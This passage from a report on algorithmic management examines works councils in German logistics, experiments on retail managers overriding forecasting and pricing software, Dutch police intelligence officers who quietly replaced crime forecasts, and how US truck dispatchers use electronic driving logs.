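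Some works councils are strong enough to do that. Godino and colleagues studied a Spanish train factory with about 700 operators, 90% of them union members by the works council's estimate. New software required operators to clock in and out of every small step, which gave managers a live view of their work. Management also wanted to replace team bonuses with individual ones, and the works council campaigned against this with a "pact of no collaboration". Even here, managers got detailed data, and the conflict was over how they could use it. The researchers could not get an interview with current management, whose account may differ.

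Works councils can protect supervisors' discretion, but they also limit how supervisors can use data. At LogisticsCorp, a shift leader cannot use the sensor data to show that a particular worker is slow, though some shift leaders might want to. Headquarters also cannot use the data to ask why the shift leader let that worker off. Supervisors under such an agreement probably know less about individual workers but have more freedom to judge them by what they see on the floor.

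That depends on managers respecting the agreement. *Improving Working Conditions in German Warehouse Logistics* (Lee and Hassel, 2026) draws on 48 interviews with workers, managers and works council members. One works council member had insisted that the warehouse's management software must not track individual performance. Managers could still see the data and might use it implicitly, which could cost workers on short contracts their jobs. Such use would be hard to prove, because a manager can let a temporary contract run out without mentioning a pick rate.

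Works councils can also restrict managers directly. At one warehouse, the works council ended an agreement that had capped agency workers at 15% of the workforce, because permanent staff feared that agency workers were replacing them. It told the employer that, unless the two sides found another solution, it would treat every assignment of an agency worker as a formal recruitment. This would make it much harder for a manager to bring in extra people for a busy week.

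Only around 10% of German warehouses have a works council, and Lee and Hassel found that even those councils usually get involved after management has decided what to buy. By then, a supervisor's screen and the data on it may be hard to change.

Earlier consultation might help employers too. The OECD's *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* describes a laboratory experiment at three German manufacturers, in which workers took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system. Workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design they thought would improve jobs and preserve the productivity gains. A simulation cannot show whether supervisors would stick to the design when orders piled up.

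### Technology, company strategy or labour law?

The table compares the dark stores with LogisticsCorp.

| | Dark stores | LogisticsCorp |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets targets | The company, for individual pickers and riders | Headquarters, for whole sites |
| Who sees individual data | Store managers, who track each rider's performance | Nobody, if the company keeps to the agreement |
| What supervisors may change | Warnings and dismissals, under pressure from above; not the stock or how the app bundles orders | What to measure at their site and which improvements to propose |
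| What worker representation alters | In Spain, works councils may ask how the algorithms work | The works councils made participation voluntary and ruled out individual monitoring |

Technology explains part of the contrast. A dark store's app assigns tasks all day, whereas LogisticsCorp's sensors measure a process for two weeks, so supervisors at LogisticsCorp stood to lose less discretion. But the software's capabilities do not determine how a firm uses it, as LogisticsCorp's ban on real-time monitoring shows. Cheon and Erickson point out that managers at Amazon also kept more discretion than some theorists had expected.

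Adoption rates do not explain much either. In the OECD survey, adoption was 78% in both Germany and Spain. *Algorithmic Management*, an overview of the research, cites a survey in which scheduling was the most common use in the two countries, and notes that scheduling tools tend to depend on human managers' input. Neither finding shows how often a supervisor can reject a schedule.

Company strategy accounts for more of the detail. In the dark stores, work became more intense as investors demanded profits, and one German rider linked the loss of small freedoms to the company's poor finances. The Spanish operation that halved its picking time did so by lowering the target, without needing new software. LogisticsCorp's headquarters, by contrast, initially wanted to understand its processes. It might have behaved differently if it had been losing money as quickly as the delivery firms.

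Firms can also operate without supervisors from the start. *The Ghost of Middle Management* argues that platform firms leave out middle-management roles entirely, and that software replaces them imperfectly while workers do the remaining tasks without pay. Dark stores use similar apps but kept their store managers and shift leaders, presumably because a grocery site needs someone to run it.

Labour law clearly mattered at LogisticsCorp, and Krzywdzinski and colleagues regard something like Germany's system as a prerequisite for worker-friendly algorithmic management. But Gorillas also operated in Germany, and its managers tracked each rider and dismissed workers on probation for missing one shift. National law alone therefore cannot explain the difference between the two companies. The rights it gives workers are of little use where nobody has organised to exercise them. Zanoni, Alberti and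 colleagues (2025), in *Humans in Digitalised Logistics*, found close monitoring in warehouses in Belgium, Poland and the UK, where workers' representatives often had little or no involvement in decisions about technology.

A fairer test of what works councils do would compare firms with similar software in the same country. *Algorithmic Management in the Food Delivery Sector* comes fairly close. It examines a large delivery company with a works council and finds no evidence that the software was meant to profile or discipline individual couriers. Workers at Gorillas described something very different. The works council may explain the difference, but a company that already intended to treat its couriers less harshly might also have been less inclined to oppose a works council.

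## Retail managers who override ordering, pricing and staffing recommendations: does it help?

Amazon could not easily tell whether managers were right to override its staffing software, but retail chains are better able to test overrides because they run hundreds of similar shops. They can act on managers' changes in some shops, ignore them in others and compare the profits. At one US car-parts retailer, overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6%. In a later experiment, also with car parts, managers' changes to forecasts raised profits by nearly 5%.

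The managers in those experiments were buyers who made decisions for many shops, so they were middle managers rather than frontline supervisors. There is less evidence about managers who run a single shop.

### From a forecast to an order, a price or a shift

Retail software usually starts with a forecast of how much customers will buy. To calculate an order, it adds a reserve to the forecast and subtracts the stock the shop already has. Suppose the forecast is 60 punnets of strawberries before the next delivery, the reserve is 10 and the shop has 25 left. The software orders 45. A manager who knows about a school fair could give the software better information by raising the forecast to 90, and it would then order 75. The manager could also leave the forecast alone and replace the software's order with a larger one.

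Software can set clearance prices in a similar way. Caro and Gallien (2011) designed a process for the Spanish fashion chain Zara in which a program uses a demand forecast to look for the best prices. Managers see the recommended prices and can enter different ones. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues report that algorithms price the vast majority of products at the online retailer Zalando, where managers monitor the prices and can override them.

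Staffing recommendations take more steps. Kronos' *About Forecasting*, a guide to scheduling software, explains that the program combines a forecast of business volume with labour standards, the amount of work each task takes. It converts these into hours of work for each job, and then into the number of employees needed in every 15-minute interval. A scheduling engine uses those numbers to draw up shifts. If a shop expects 30 customers at the tills in 15 minutes and allows two minutes for each, it has 60 minutes of work and needs four cashiers. A manager who thinks two minutes is too short can add a fifth, but the software will recommend four again next week unless someone changes the standard.

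### Two experiments with car parts

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied merchants, the corporate buyers who decide which parts a retailer's shops stock. A software tool forecast demand for each product in each shop, using data such as local car registrations, the weather and the product's history, and flagged poor sellers for removal. The merchants overrode more than half of these recommendations and kept the products. To test whether the merchants had useful information that the software lacked, the researchers had the retailer follow the overrides in some shops and ignore them in a random selection of others. The experiment lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

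Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it by more than 23% for growth-stage products, which are new to the market, but reduced it for mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range.

The researchers' explanation is that the software has no sales history for new parts, whereas merchants can ask suppliers about them. Car dealers handle replacement parts while a car is under warranty and buy them from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers learn early which parts are selling. In interviews, the researchers heard that merchants and suppliers often talk about this.

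Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, tested a different kind of override. Merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the demand forecast used by an inventory algorithm. Their changes raised profits by an average of 4.92% compared with automation alone.

The gains from overrides were very uneven. In a web appendix covering 24 merchants and 17,476 products, Kesavan and colleagues rank the products by the gross margin each earned in the previous year and divide them into ten equal groups. The top two groups account for 97% of the net gain. In three of the bottom five, automation earned more without overrides. If the merchants had not overridden it in those three groups, the total gain would have been about a tenth larger.

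Merchants were again most useful with new products. When they could make changes, mean squared error (the average of the squared gaps between forecast and actual demand) fell from 5.98 to 2.35 for growth products, but only from 2.26 to 2.25 for established products.

The appendix also shows when managers' changes make a forecast less noisy. If ε is the algorithm's error and η is the manager's change, the variance of the new error is:

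var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

Managers' changes to forecasts, η, add their own variance, var(η). They reduce the total variance only if they tend to offset the algorithm's errors, ε, strongly enough that cov(ε, η) is below −½var(η). In the experiment, var(η) was about 2,361 and the covariance about −2,065, so the changes reduced the total variance by about 1,770. But managers with real information can still make forecasts worse if they also make many changes unrelated to the errors.

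More accurate forecasts and higher profits don't always go together. Merchants' changes added more profit for products from large suppliers than for those from small ones, but they did not make forecasts measurably more accurate for either group.

The two experiments may have had opposite results because managers do better when they correct the software's information and leave the calculation to it. Similarly, Flicker (2025), as summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, found in eight experiments that converting managers' forecasts into corrected estimates of demand led to better inventory decisions than either the managers' own orders or an algorithm alone. But the car-parts experiments also involved different decisions. In the earlier one, an override meant keeping a product that the software expected to sell badly, while in the later one merchants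 could raise or lower a forecast.

In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets analysed around 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Managers' adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward ones typically improved it, particularly if they were large.

### Why an average loss does not make discretion worthless

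Suppose managers make 100 overrides. Compared with following the recommendations, 60 of them lose the firm 10 euros each and 40 gain it 8 euros each. The firm loses 600 euros and gains 320, a net loss of 280. Banning overrides would avoid that loss, but it would also rule out the 320 euros the firm could gain if managers overrode only in the 40 good cases.

Nobody can pick out exactly those 40 cases in advance, but the firm doesn't need perfect selection. With these amounts, an override is worth making if its chance of being right is above 10/18, or about 56%. Suppose 30 of the good overrides and only ten of the bad ones were for new products. Allowing overrides only for new products would then gain 30 × 8 − 10 × 10, or 140 euros. The first car-parts experiment points to a rule of this kind. George Mason University's article suggests that merchants might choose which products to stock while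 the algorithm allocates them to shops.

The example assumes that someone knows what each override gained or lost. In practice, even a randomised experiment only estimates the average effect of overrides on a group of products, so a firm can't tell whether a particular override was right.

### Why Zara's managers cut prices too soon

Zara's records show how often managers followed recommendations, but less clearly what the overrides cost. In a 2008 trial in Belgium and Ireland, the new pricing process raised clearance revenue by about 6% compared with the old manual one. Zara assumed that managers elsewhere would follow the recommendations willingly, partly because their pay rose with revenue, which the software was designed to maximise.

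Many Zara managers did not follow the prices recommended to them for clearance sales. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, analysed seven of these sales between 2010 and 2013. In the first, which covered 56 countries, managers accepted the recommended price 61.0% of the time in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% of the time in franchise countries. The median recommendation was to leave a price unchanged, but managers' median decision was to cut it by about 20%.

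Managers seem to have kept following an old rule of thumb. Before they had the software, they cut a price if the stock looked likely to outlast the sale, or if the cut would merge two price categories and leave fewer prices to set. They usually aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock. But selling everything can bring in less money. For example, a shop takes 1,600 euros if it sells 80 of its 100 jumpers at 20 euros each, but only 1,500 if it sells all 100 at 15. The researchers found that managers were more likely to reject a recommendation the longer the stock was likely to last.

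Zara first responded by showing managers a measure of their revenue on the screen, but this had no significant effect on how often they followed the software. A year later it added each manager's figure for the same week of the previous year. Adherence in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to countries where Zara owned the shops.

Adherence rose by 15 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the software least and fell by about five points among those who had followed it most. Some of this contrast may be regression to the mean, because managers with unusually high or low figures in one period tend to be closer to average in the next. That would not explain the overall increase in adherence. Revenue improved too, but Zara made the changes everywhere at once, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from managers following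 the software.

### Shop managers who change orders and schedules

Shop managers' overrides seem to work better for staff schedules than for stock. According to Harvard Business School's list of publications, Kwon, Raman and Tamayo examined five years of records from a grocery chain with more than 500 stores, which used an AI tool to forecast demand and schedule staff. The abstract of Kwon's *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (2024) describes this work as showing how managers can increase their stores' labour productivity by overriding the tool.

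The researchers used the chain's own records rather than a randomised experiment, so the effect of the overrides is harder to isolate. Stores where managers make good changes to schedules may also be better run in other ways. But the finding is plausible, because a store manager knows which cashier is quick and who has just called in sick.

Managers' overrides look less helpful in ordering. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment, found that store managers often delayed orders that the system recommended and rushed to place orders that it didn't. The study attributes this behaviour to managers' biases. When to reorder a familiar product depends mostly on stock and past sales, which the software already has.

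### Why managers override

Local knowledge is the best reason to override. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* reports that at a parts retailer, the odds that managers would override a stocking recommendation were 5.71% higher for parts with volatile demand, and that their discretion improved decisions about those parts.

Some of this advantage is probably shrinking. Food Trade News (2026) describes grocery forecasts that include the weather, local event calendars and school schedules, so such a system might already account for the school fair. Retailers are also using AI for more of their ordering. Macy's is expanding an AI forecasting tool for restocking beyond a pilot (Stroh, *Macy’s rolls out AI inventory replenishment tool*, 2026), and Dollar General uses a supply-chain platform to manage ordering schedules and lead times (Stroh, *Dollar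 General deploys AI across distribution centers, stores*, 2026). Software still can't use what a supplier told a merchant over a drink unless someone records it.

Managers may also override recommendations to protect their own bonuses. A manager whose bonus depends on never running out of strawberries will order too many, because the firm pays for those that rot. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that discretion can harm performance when stakeholder pressure or misaligned incentives influence decisions. But the Zara managers had a financial reason to maximise revenue and still cut prices too soon, so better incentives alone may not be enough.

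Other overrides come from distrust. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports that managers react more strongly to poor performance from an AI forecasting system than from a traditional model, partly because they expect more from AI. They make fewer adjustments as a system improves, so their distrust responds to evidence. Wanting control also leads to overrides, and people resist algorithms less when they have some say over the result.

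Even without any of these motives, managers can find it hard to judge how much their own knowledge is worth. In three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), people tended to take the same weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, whether or not they had useful private information. Suppose the software predicts sales of 100, and a manager who expects 140 always settles halfway, at 120. That is too low if the manager knows about a fair that will push sales to 140, and too high if the manager only has a hunch and the software is right. Telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced this problem. For example, a manager who knows that the forecast already includes the fair has no reason to add to it.

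### Why managers stop, and what compliance rates measure

A heavy workload can lead managers to override recommendations more often or less often. At Zara, franchise managers became slightly less likely to deviate from recommendations as the number of prices they had to set increased, which may be because checking recommendations takes effort. Managers in countries where Zara owned the shops became more likely to deviate, probably because they fell back on the old rule of thumb and merged price categories to save work. These managers made their decisions at headquarters in Spain, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that comparison with their peers may have made them less willing to leave a difficult decision to the software.

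Having to justify each change can also lead managers to make fewer of them. This might help if they stopped adjusting low-margin products, where changes in the second car-parts experiment often had no effect or lost money. But managers will tend to drop the changes that are hardest to explain, and some of those may be valuable. For example, a supplier's tip that a part will sell is harder to document than last month's sales.

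Firms can discourage overrides more directly by counting them, as Amazon planned to do. *Why Your Best Managers Ignore Your Scheduling System*, an article by the software vendor Fourth, advises firms to focus on one or two behaviours, such as reducing manual overrides or following the system's labour targets more closely. If a firm's best managers do ignore the system, as the title suggests, they will rank near the bottom on compliance.

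To see how badly such a measure can go wrong, suppose four managers each face the 100 cases from the earlier example.

| Manager | Cases overridden | Compliance rate | Result compared with no overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | All 100 | 0% | Loses €280 |
| Ben | The 40 good ones | 60% | Gains €320 |
| Carla | None | 100% | No difference |
| David | The 60 bad ones | 40% | Loses €600 |

Carla has the best compliance rate, but Ben earned 320 euros more. David has a better rate than Anna but lost more than twice as much.

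Compliance rates can help a firm find problems. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite a consumer electronics company whose experts were overriding its inventory system more than 80% of the time after a year. A rate that high shows that something is wrong, but the fault could lie with the software, the training or the experts. Zara investigated its low adherence and then changed the display. If it had instead rewarded managers for compliance, adherence would probably have risen without anyone learning why managers had rejected the recommended prices.

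### Is the algorithm the right yardstick?

A compliance rate counts every departure from the software's recommendations as a mistake, which makes sense only if the software has the right objective. The car-parts experiments measured profit, so they did not rely on this assumption. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca did not think a faulty objective explained the deviations at Zara, but they cite several other cases in which an algorithm may have left out relevant costs or incentives. In those cases, the designers improved the algorithm after learning why users deviated from it.

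Software is especially likely to leave out relevant costs when it schedules staff. Suppose it schedules an employee to close a shop at 11 pm and open it again at 6 am because this costs 20 euros less than the alternative. If the manager gives the morning shift to someone else, the software calculates a loss of 20 euros. But the manager may have saved money if the tired employee would have arrived late, worked slowly or called in sick.

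There is good evidence that better schedules can pay for themselves. In a randomised experiment in 2015 and 2016, the clothing retailer Gap tried measures to make schedules more predictable. Productivity rose by 5.1%, including a 3.3% increase in sales, according to Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity*. Software that only matched staff to forecast demand would have missed that gain. But the experiment tested a set of company measures, so it doesn't show that individual managers' overrides would have had the same effect.

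Some overrides could raise productivity at employees' expense. Kwon argues in a dissertation that flexible scheduling may be an important source of labour productivity, but that inconsistent schedules can make employees late or absent more often and may harm their well-being. A manager who keeps changing shifts to match demand could therefore appear effective in a study of productivity while exhausting the staff.

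Fairness between workers is a different problem because it may never affect sales. If the software gives every Saturday night to the one employee without children, a manager might share those shifts out even though this makes the schedule no cheaper. Measuring profit can show what that decision costs the firm, but not whether the firm owes the employee a fairer schedule.

Managers who override recommendations for the sake of fairness may still get it wrong. *Participatory algorithmic management for worker well being*, a study of shift scheduling, found that managers had different ideas of what a fair schedule was. Workers said their workplaces did not consistently track or use their preferences. A manager who assigns Saturday nights may be guessing who minds them least, and another may claim to be fair while giving friends the best shifts.

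Firms can deal with some of these omissions by changing the software, for example to require at least 11 hours between shifts instead of relying on each manager to notice when the gap is too short. They can also compare schedules with what happens to staff afterwards. An analysis of retail chains published by the American Association for Physician Leadership suggests that shift records can help managers identify the mix of factors that makes employees leave.

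Some bad schedules start with decisions at head office. In an experiment at a US women's clothing chain, Lambert, Henly and colleagues had randomly chosen stores post four weeks of schedules at the start of each month. Equitable Growth's *How corporate headquarters could support store managers in providing predictable work schedules* concludes from their study that headquarters could make schedules more predictable through its decisions about budgets, sales and product shipments. If a shipment arrives a day late, a store manager may have to call people in at short notice regardless of what the software recommended.

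## Dutch police: intelligence officers who translated crime forecasts for those directing patrols

Zara's managers saw the software's recommended prices on their own screens. In other organisations, someone else reads the output first and tells managers what it means. Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) call such people algorithmic brokers in *Algorithms at Work*, a review of research on how employers use algorithms to control work.

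One of the first detailed studies of algorithmic brokers took place in the Dutch police. Intelligence officers had the job of explaining a system's crime forecasts to the managers who directed patrols. Over time, the officers replaced the forecasts with their own advice, and the managers did not notice.

### What brokers translate

A crime forecast may be only a coloured square on a map and a time, such as Monday between noon and four. To choose a response, a police manager needs to know why the square is coloured. One of the Dutch intelligence officers explained that if a square is red because many crimes have happened there, police can drive around the area, but if it is red because the residents have a lot of money, it may be better to warn them and get them to improve their locks.

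Developers usually know too little about the users' work to give this kind of advice, and users often know too little about the technology. In the Dutch police, neither group was keen to learn. The data scientists worked in a different building and believed they could and should develop forecasts away from daily police work. Police managers found the system foreign (one told the intelligence officers, "You lost me at http") and left it to the intelligence officers.

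Employers may also want brokers to persuade people to accept a system, and Kellogg and colleagues note that this often means selling workers on software that controls them more closely. They cite a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that US demand for algorithmic "translators" would reach two to four million by 2026. The estimate predates language models that could write fluent explanations, so it is better evidence of what firms once expected than of how many brokers they employ now.

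Brokers can gain influence from this position. Kellogg and colleagues describe a study by Arvind Karunakaran in which low-status crime analysts in a police department took on more responsibility because they acquired, cleaned and combined the data for a forecasting system.

### How the system made a forecast

The Dutch police built their Crime Anticipation System (CAS) themselves, partly to avoid sharing sensitive data with a supplier. It divided the country into squares 125 metres wide and estimated the risk of crimes such as burglary and car theft in each.

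Waardenburg's dissertation *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), based on fieldwork with the police, explains that CAS used logistic regression, a common statistical method for estimating the probability of an event. The data scientists trained it on three years of records. For every square, they included 28 variables about crime, such as the time since the last burglary, and 19 about the population, such as the average house price and the number of one-parent households. They left out data on individuals to prevent profiling.

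In its standard form, a logistic regression with 47 variables looks like this, where p is the probability of a burglary in a square over the next two weeks:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

Each x is the value of a variable in that square, and each b is a weight that the model learned from past crimes. The software then coloured the squares whose probability exceeded a threshold, using darker colours for higher risks.

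### From copying forecasts to replacing them

Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva published the study of the intelligence officers in 2022 as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, and a version of it is a chapter of Waardenburg's dissertation. Waardenburg followed the intelligence department of a police station in a large Dutch city for 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019. She spent 565 hours observing the officers, did some of their work herself and sat in on 47 management meetings. She also held 33 formal interviews with intelligence officers, data scientists, police managers and patrol officers.

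Before CAS, intelligence officers had a low-status job in a back office, searching databases for colleagues who couldn't access them. When the police tested CAS in 2015, evaluators from the police academy suggested that intelligence officers could also update the forecasts, add information and explain why the system had forecast a crime. The data scientists agreed but didn't think the officers needed to understand the model, and one said that they "just get the maps".

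At first the officers acted as what the researchers call messengers. Every week they clicked through 42 four-hour periods for each of four types of crime, 168 selections in all, and typed any forecasts into a Word document. They did not know what managers needed and feared leaving out a forecast that might come true, so they included everything. The managers found the lists too long to be useful.

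The officers then became interpreters of the forecasts. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show the reasons for each forecast, and one officer said that even the top three variables would help. The data scientists replied that the algorithm did not easily show these reasons and sent a list of all the variables.

So the officers looked for explanations in police records. For example, they wondered why CAS so often predicted burglaries in the morning. When residents come home from work to find a broken window, the police report gives the period in which the burglary could have happened, such as 8 am to 6 pm. The officers concluded that CAS used only the start of that period, which would make a burglary at 3 pm look like one at 8 am. They suggested a different calculation, but the data scientists said their own method was the only scientifically proven one. When an officer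 reported that CAS was forecasting car break-ins in a place where cars weren't allowed, a data scientist insisted that the place was a car park.

The officers had more success with the police managers, who told them to provide as little as possible. The officers cut the weekly list from an average of 28 time periods to five, and from 56 locations to two. They also added details that might explain a forecast, such as outdated locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts. They sometimes named possible suspects at the managers' urging.

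Managers began to use the forecasts and gave the officers about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings. Around this time, the station won a national award for the largest fall in burglaries, 47% in a year. Managers credited CAS with much of the fall, but the award is weak evidence that the system worked. Some station has the largest fall every year, and Waardenburg notes that criminals may have been moving from burglary to cybercrime. The managers were also acting on a list from which the officers had removed nearly all the locations CAS had flagged.

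Finally, the officers became curators, who chose for themselves which problems to bring to managers. They asked the local IT desk for an Excel-based tool that helped them label police reports and look for patterns. It made no forecasts, but they could see how it reached its results. They now identified a problem first and sometimes then checked whether the CAS forecasts matched. In meetings they showed a single slide with brief advice, such as testing drivers for alcohol and drugs at certain locations on weekend nights, and no source.

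The head of the intelligence department told staff not to tell police managers which tools they used, because managers only needed a clear recommendation. Managers showed little curiosity anyway, looking at their phones during the presentations and then usually doing what the officers advised. One intelligence officer said of the department's advice, "We don't refer to CAS anymore." Yet one manager praised CAS for giving direction to police work, and had assumed that people who knew about it had thought the recommendations through.

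### Was the model really impossible to understand?

The intelligence officers' authority rested partly on a misunderstanding. Managers trusted them as experts on CAS, but the officers could consult police records and couldn't see why the system made a particular forecast. Waardenburg and her co-authors argue that machine learning prevents brokers such as these officers from understanding how predictions are made, so they end up using their own judgment instead.

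That seems too strong for this system. A logistic regression adds its terms together, so anyone with the weights can compare a square with an average one and see which variables raise its risk most. Suppose the weight on recent burglaries is 0.5, and a square has had three more than average. This adds 1.5 to the sum and multiplies the odds of another burglary by about 4.5. If higher house prices add only 0.2, they multiply the odds by about 1.2. Recent burglaries are then the main reason for the forecast, which helps the officer who wanted to choose between patrols and better locks.

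The officers had asked for the top three variables, and a model of this kind can usually provide them. The list would be imperfect because variables such as the numbers of addresses and inhabitants overlap, so their effects are hard to separate. Even a perfect list of weights would not show why burglars chose a street. But the barrier at this station probably had as much to do with the two groups meeting only about twice a year as with the mathematics. More complex models can be much harder to explain, so the researchers' argument may apply better to them.

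### Who decided where patrols went?

Police managers could still send patrols wherever they liked, but they never saw the full forecast, so they could hardly overrule it. When the intelligence officers cut 56 locations to two, they made most of the choice before the meeting began. A manager could reject both locations but had no way of knowing whether one of the other 54 was better.

The managers contributed to their own loss of discretion by asking the intelligence officers for short advice, as they had little time for anything else. They thought they were delegating only the explanation of forecasts, but by the end they had also delegated the decision whether to use the forecasts at all.

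Patrol officers found it harder to ignore the advice once managers took it seriously. One recalled that CAS used to be a notice that burglary was more likely in an area, and someone would hope that police drove around there. Later, patrols had to report at the end of a shift that they had been to the area.

It also becomes hard to say who is responsible when patrols go to the wrong place. The intelligence officers deleted burglary forecasts for areas with no burglaries in the previous week. Suppose they delete the forecast for one neighbourhood, the manager sends patrols elsewhere, and burglars break into three houses in that neighbourhood. The manager can reasonably say the decision followed expert advice, the intelligence officers that the manager was free to reject their advice, and the data scientists that CAS had forecast the burglaries. Unless someone kept the original list of forecasts,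 nobody else can check what happened.

Managers can already see from last week's reports where burglaries are happening, so a forecast for a quiet area is one of the few that could tell them something new. The deletions might still have been sensible, but Waardenburg studied how the officers worked and did not measure whether their advice prevented more crime than the original forecasts would have.

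The police could have tested this. If burglaries normally follow at 14 of the 56 listed locations, two chosen at random would include 0.5 of those 14 on average, and the officers' two picks should include more. But patrols may deter burglars and make a good pick look like a bad one. The police would therefore have to withhold extra patrols from some of the officers' picks, chosen at random, much as the car-parts retailer ignored its merchants' overrides in some shops. This is harder to ask of a police force than of a retailer, though patrols can't visit every location anyway.

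### What happened to the system

CAS spread despite the doubts of the intelligence officers who explained its forecasts. *Predictive policing*, an article on two Dutch systems, reports that police had introduced it nationwide by 2019, which made the Netherlands the first country to use predictive policing on a national scale. At regional and national meetings near the end of the fieldwork, Waardenburg heard intelligence officers from other stations also emphasise the need to replace the forecasts.

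The model became simpler. Until 2022 it used neighbourhood statistics such as income and household composition. The government's latest description, in the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, mentions only two kinds of indicator: how many crimes of a given type occurred in or around a square over 12 weeks, and how many known suspects of that crime lived nearby. If that description is complete, it should have been fairly easy to explain why a square was red.

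Police phased CAS out from 1 December 2025. The newspaper NRC reported in February 2026 that they had done so quietly, according to a record from the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026). A month later, answering questions about the decision, justice minister Van Weel (2026) wrote in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme…’* that CAS had helped several teams but that its exact operational value was unclear. According to the minister, CAS no longer met police standards for algorithms, and police judged that fixing it would take more effort than it was worth. Debrauwer and Davidson (2026) reported in *Politie-algoritme ‘voorspelde’ jarenlang misdaad. Zonder bewijs dat het werkte* that the algorithm had forecast crime for years without evidence that it worked.

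The intelligence officers had reached a similar conclusion years earlier. They kept it from police managers, who therefore went on believing that CAS was useful. Where officers replaced the forecasts, nobody could tell from crime figures what CAS had contributed. This may be one reason its value remained unclear, though Van Weel did not mention it, and the effect of any attempt to prevent crime is hard to measure.

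### A safeguard or a hidden decision?

Official accounts presented the brokers as a safeguard. The "human intervention" section of the Algorithm Register explains that staff combined CAS results with other police information to recommend where to send people and resources. Van Weel likewise told parliament that police always needed further information and human judgment before acting on a forecast.

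There is a good case for having intelligence officers interpret the forecasts. They could notice that cars weren't allowed in a place where CAS predicted car break-ins, or that police had just caught the burglar responsible for a series of crimes. Amazon managers do something similar when they ask about a broken machine before criticising a worker's rate. Without the officers' explanations, police managers had mostly ignored the forecasts.

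But human judgment can also undo a safeguard built into the software. The data scientists had kept individuals out of the model to prevent profiling, and Van Weel stressed that its results never concerned a person or a group. At Waardenburg's station, the officers added suspects to the forecasts, which an audit of CAS alone would have missed. That might be ordinary police work if they had evidence linking a suspect to recent burglaries. It is more worrying if they named someone mainly because that person had a record and the map marked the area red, since a patrol might then treat the name as part of the forecast.

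The officers' hidden choices are harder to defend than their interpretations. An officer who deletes 54 locations can keep the full list and note the reasons so a manager or auditor can check them later, but nobody can check if he replaces the forecasts while managers believe they are still using CAS. Waardenburg recommends regulation and close monitoring to keep brokers like these officers from going beyond translation. That might have stopped them from abandoning CAS, but it might also have forced them to pass on forecasts they had good reason to distrust. Letting them reject forecasts openly would have been better, because the police might then have learned sooner that the system had problems.

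Waardenburg also recommends involving developers and users in each other's work from the start, which would leave less for brokers to translate. In a 2021 study by Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, as summarised by VU Amsterdam, the developers of a hiring system tried to exclude experts' knowledge but ended up bringing it back in. The police data scientists might have fixed the burglary times if they had also brought in experts' knowledge.

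Companies have people in similar positions, such as the process engineers at LogisticsCorp who interpreted sensor data for local managers. If an HR analyst receives a list of 56 employees likely to resign and tells a department head about two, the analyst is making the same kind of choice as the intelligence officers. The department head may never learn that the list was longer or that the analyst relied on office gossip instead of the model's results.

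Language models can now write the explanations, but this does not remove the problem. A model that receives the weights behind a forecast can put them into plain words, but one that receives only the map and a description of the neighbourhood has to look for plausible reasons, as the intelligence officers did. A manager may not be able to tell which kind of explanation they are reading. A model could also explain all 56 locations in seconds, but managers who want as little information as possible would still read about only a few, and someone would have to choose those few or decide how the software should choose them.

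## Truck dispatchers and fleet managers: supervising drivers through electronic logs and cameras

Dispatchers at US trucking firms, who assign loads and direct drivers by phone or message, see their data directly, whereas Dutch police managers saw only the forecasts that intelligence officers chose to show them. A dispatcher may never meet a driver in person, but can see on a screen where the truck is, whether it is moving and how many more hours the driver can legally drive.

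Federal law limits driving hours, and nobody at the firm has the right to override those limits. But dispatchers decide what to do when a load is running late, and they can press the driver to make up the time. At some firms, office staff have falsified the logs.

### What the log records and who can change it

An electronic logging device (ELD) connects to a truck's engine and records when the truck is moving and, at intervals, where it is. The driver enters what the device cannot detect, such as whether time in a parked truck was work or rest. Federal law has required most commercial truck drivers to use ELDs since December 2017, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*.

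Many carriers, or trucking firms, buy the electronic logging device as part of a fleet-management system that lets them watch the logs live, which the law does not require. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* describes the government mandate as the basis for much wider corporate surveillance of truckers.

Office staff cannot legally rewrite a driver's log on their own. Under Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) rules, a carrier may request an edit only after the driver has certified and submitted the record, and the change takes effect only if the driver accepts it and certifies the record again (FMCSA, 2022). For example, a carrier might ask a driver who logged training as time off to change it to time on duty.

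Nobody can normally change automatically recorded driving time to rest, even with the driver's consent. FMCSA allows a few exceptions, such as when two drivers share a truck and the device credits the wrong one. J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, notes that carriers must also keep the original record and that drivers have a right to see it for six months.

A carrier's proposed edit stays on the record even if the driver refuses to certify it, according to FMCSA's *ELD guidance* (2020). An inspector who sees the proposal might suspect the driver of hiding working time, or the carrier of trying to hide it.

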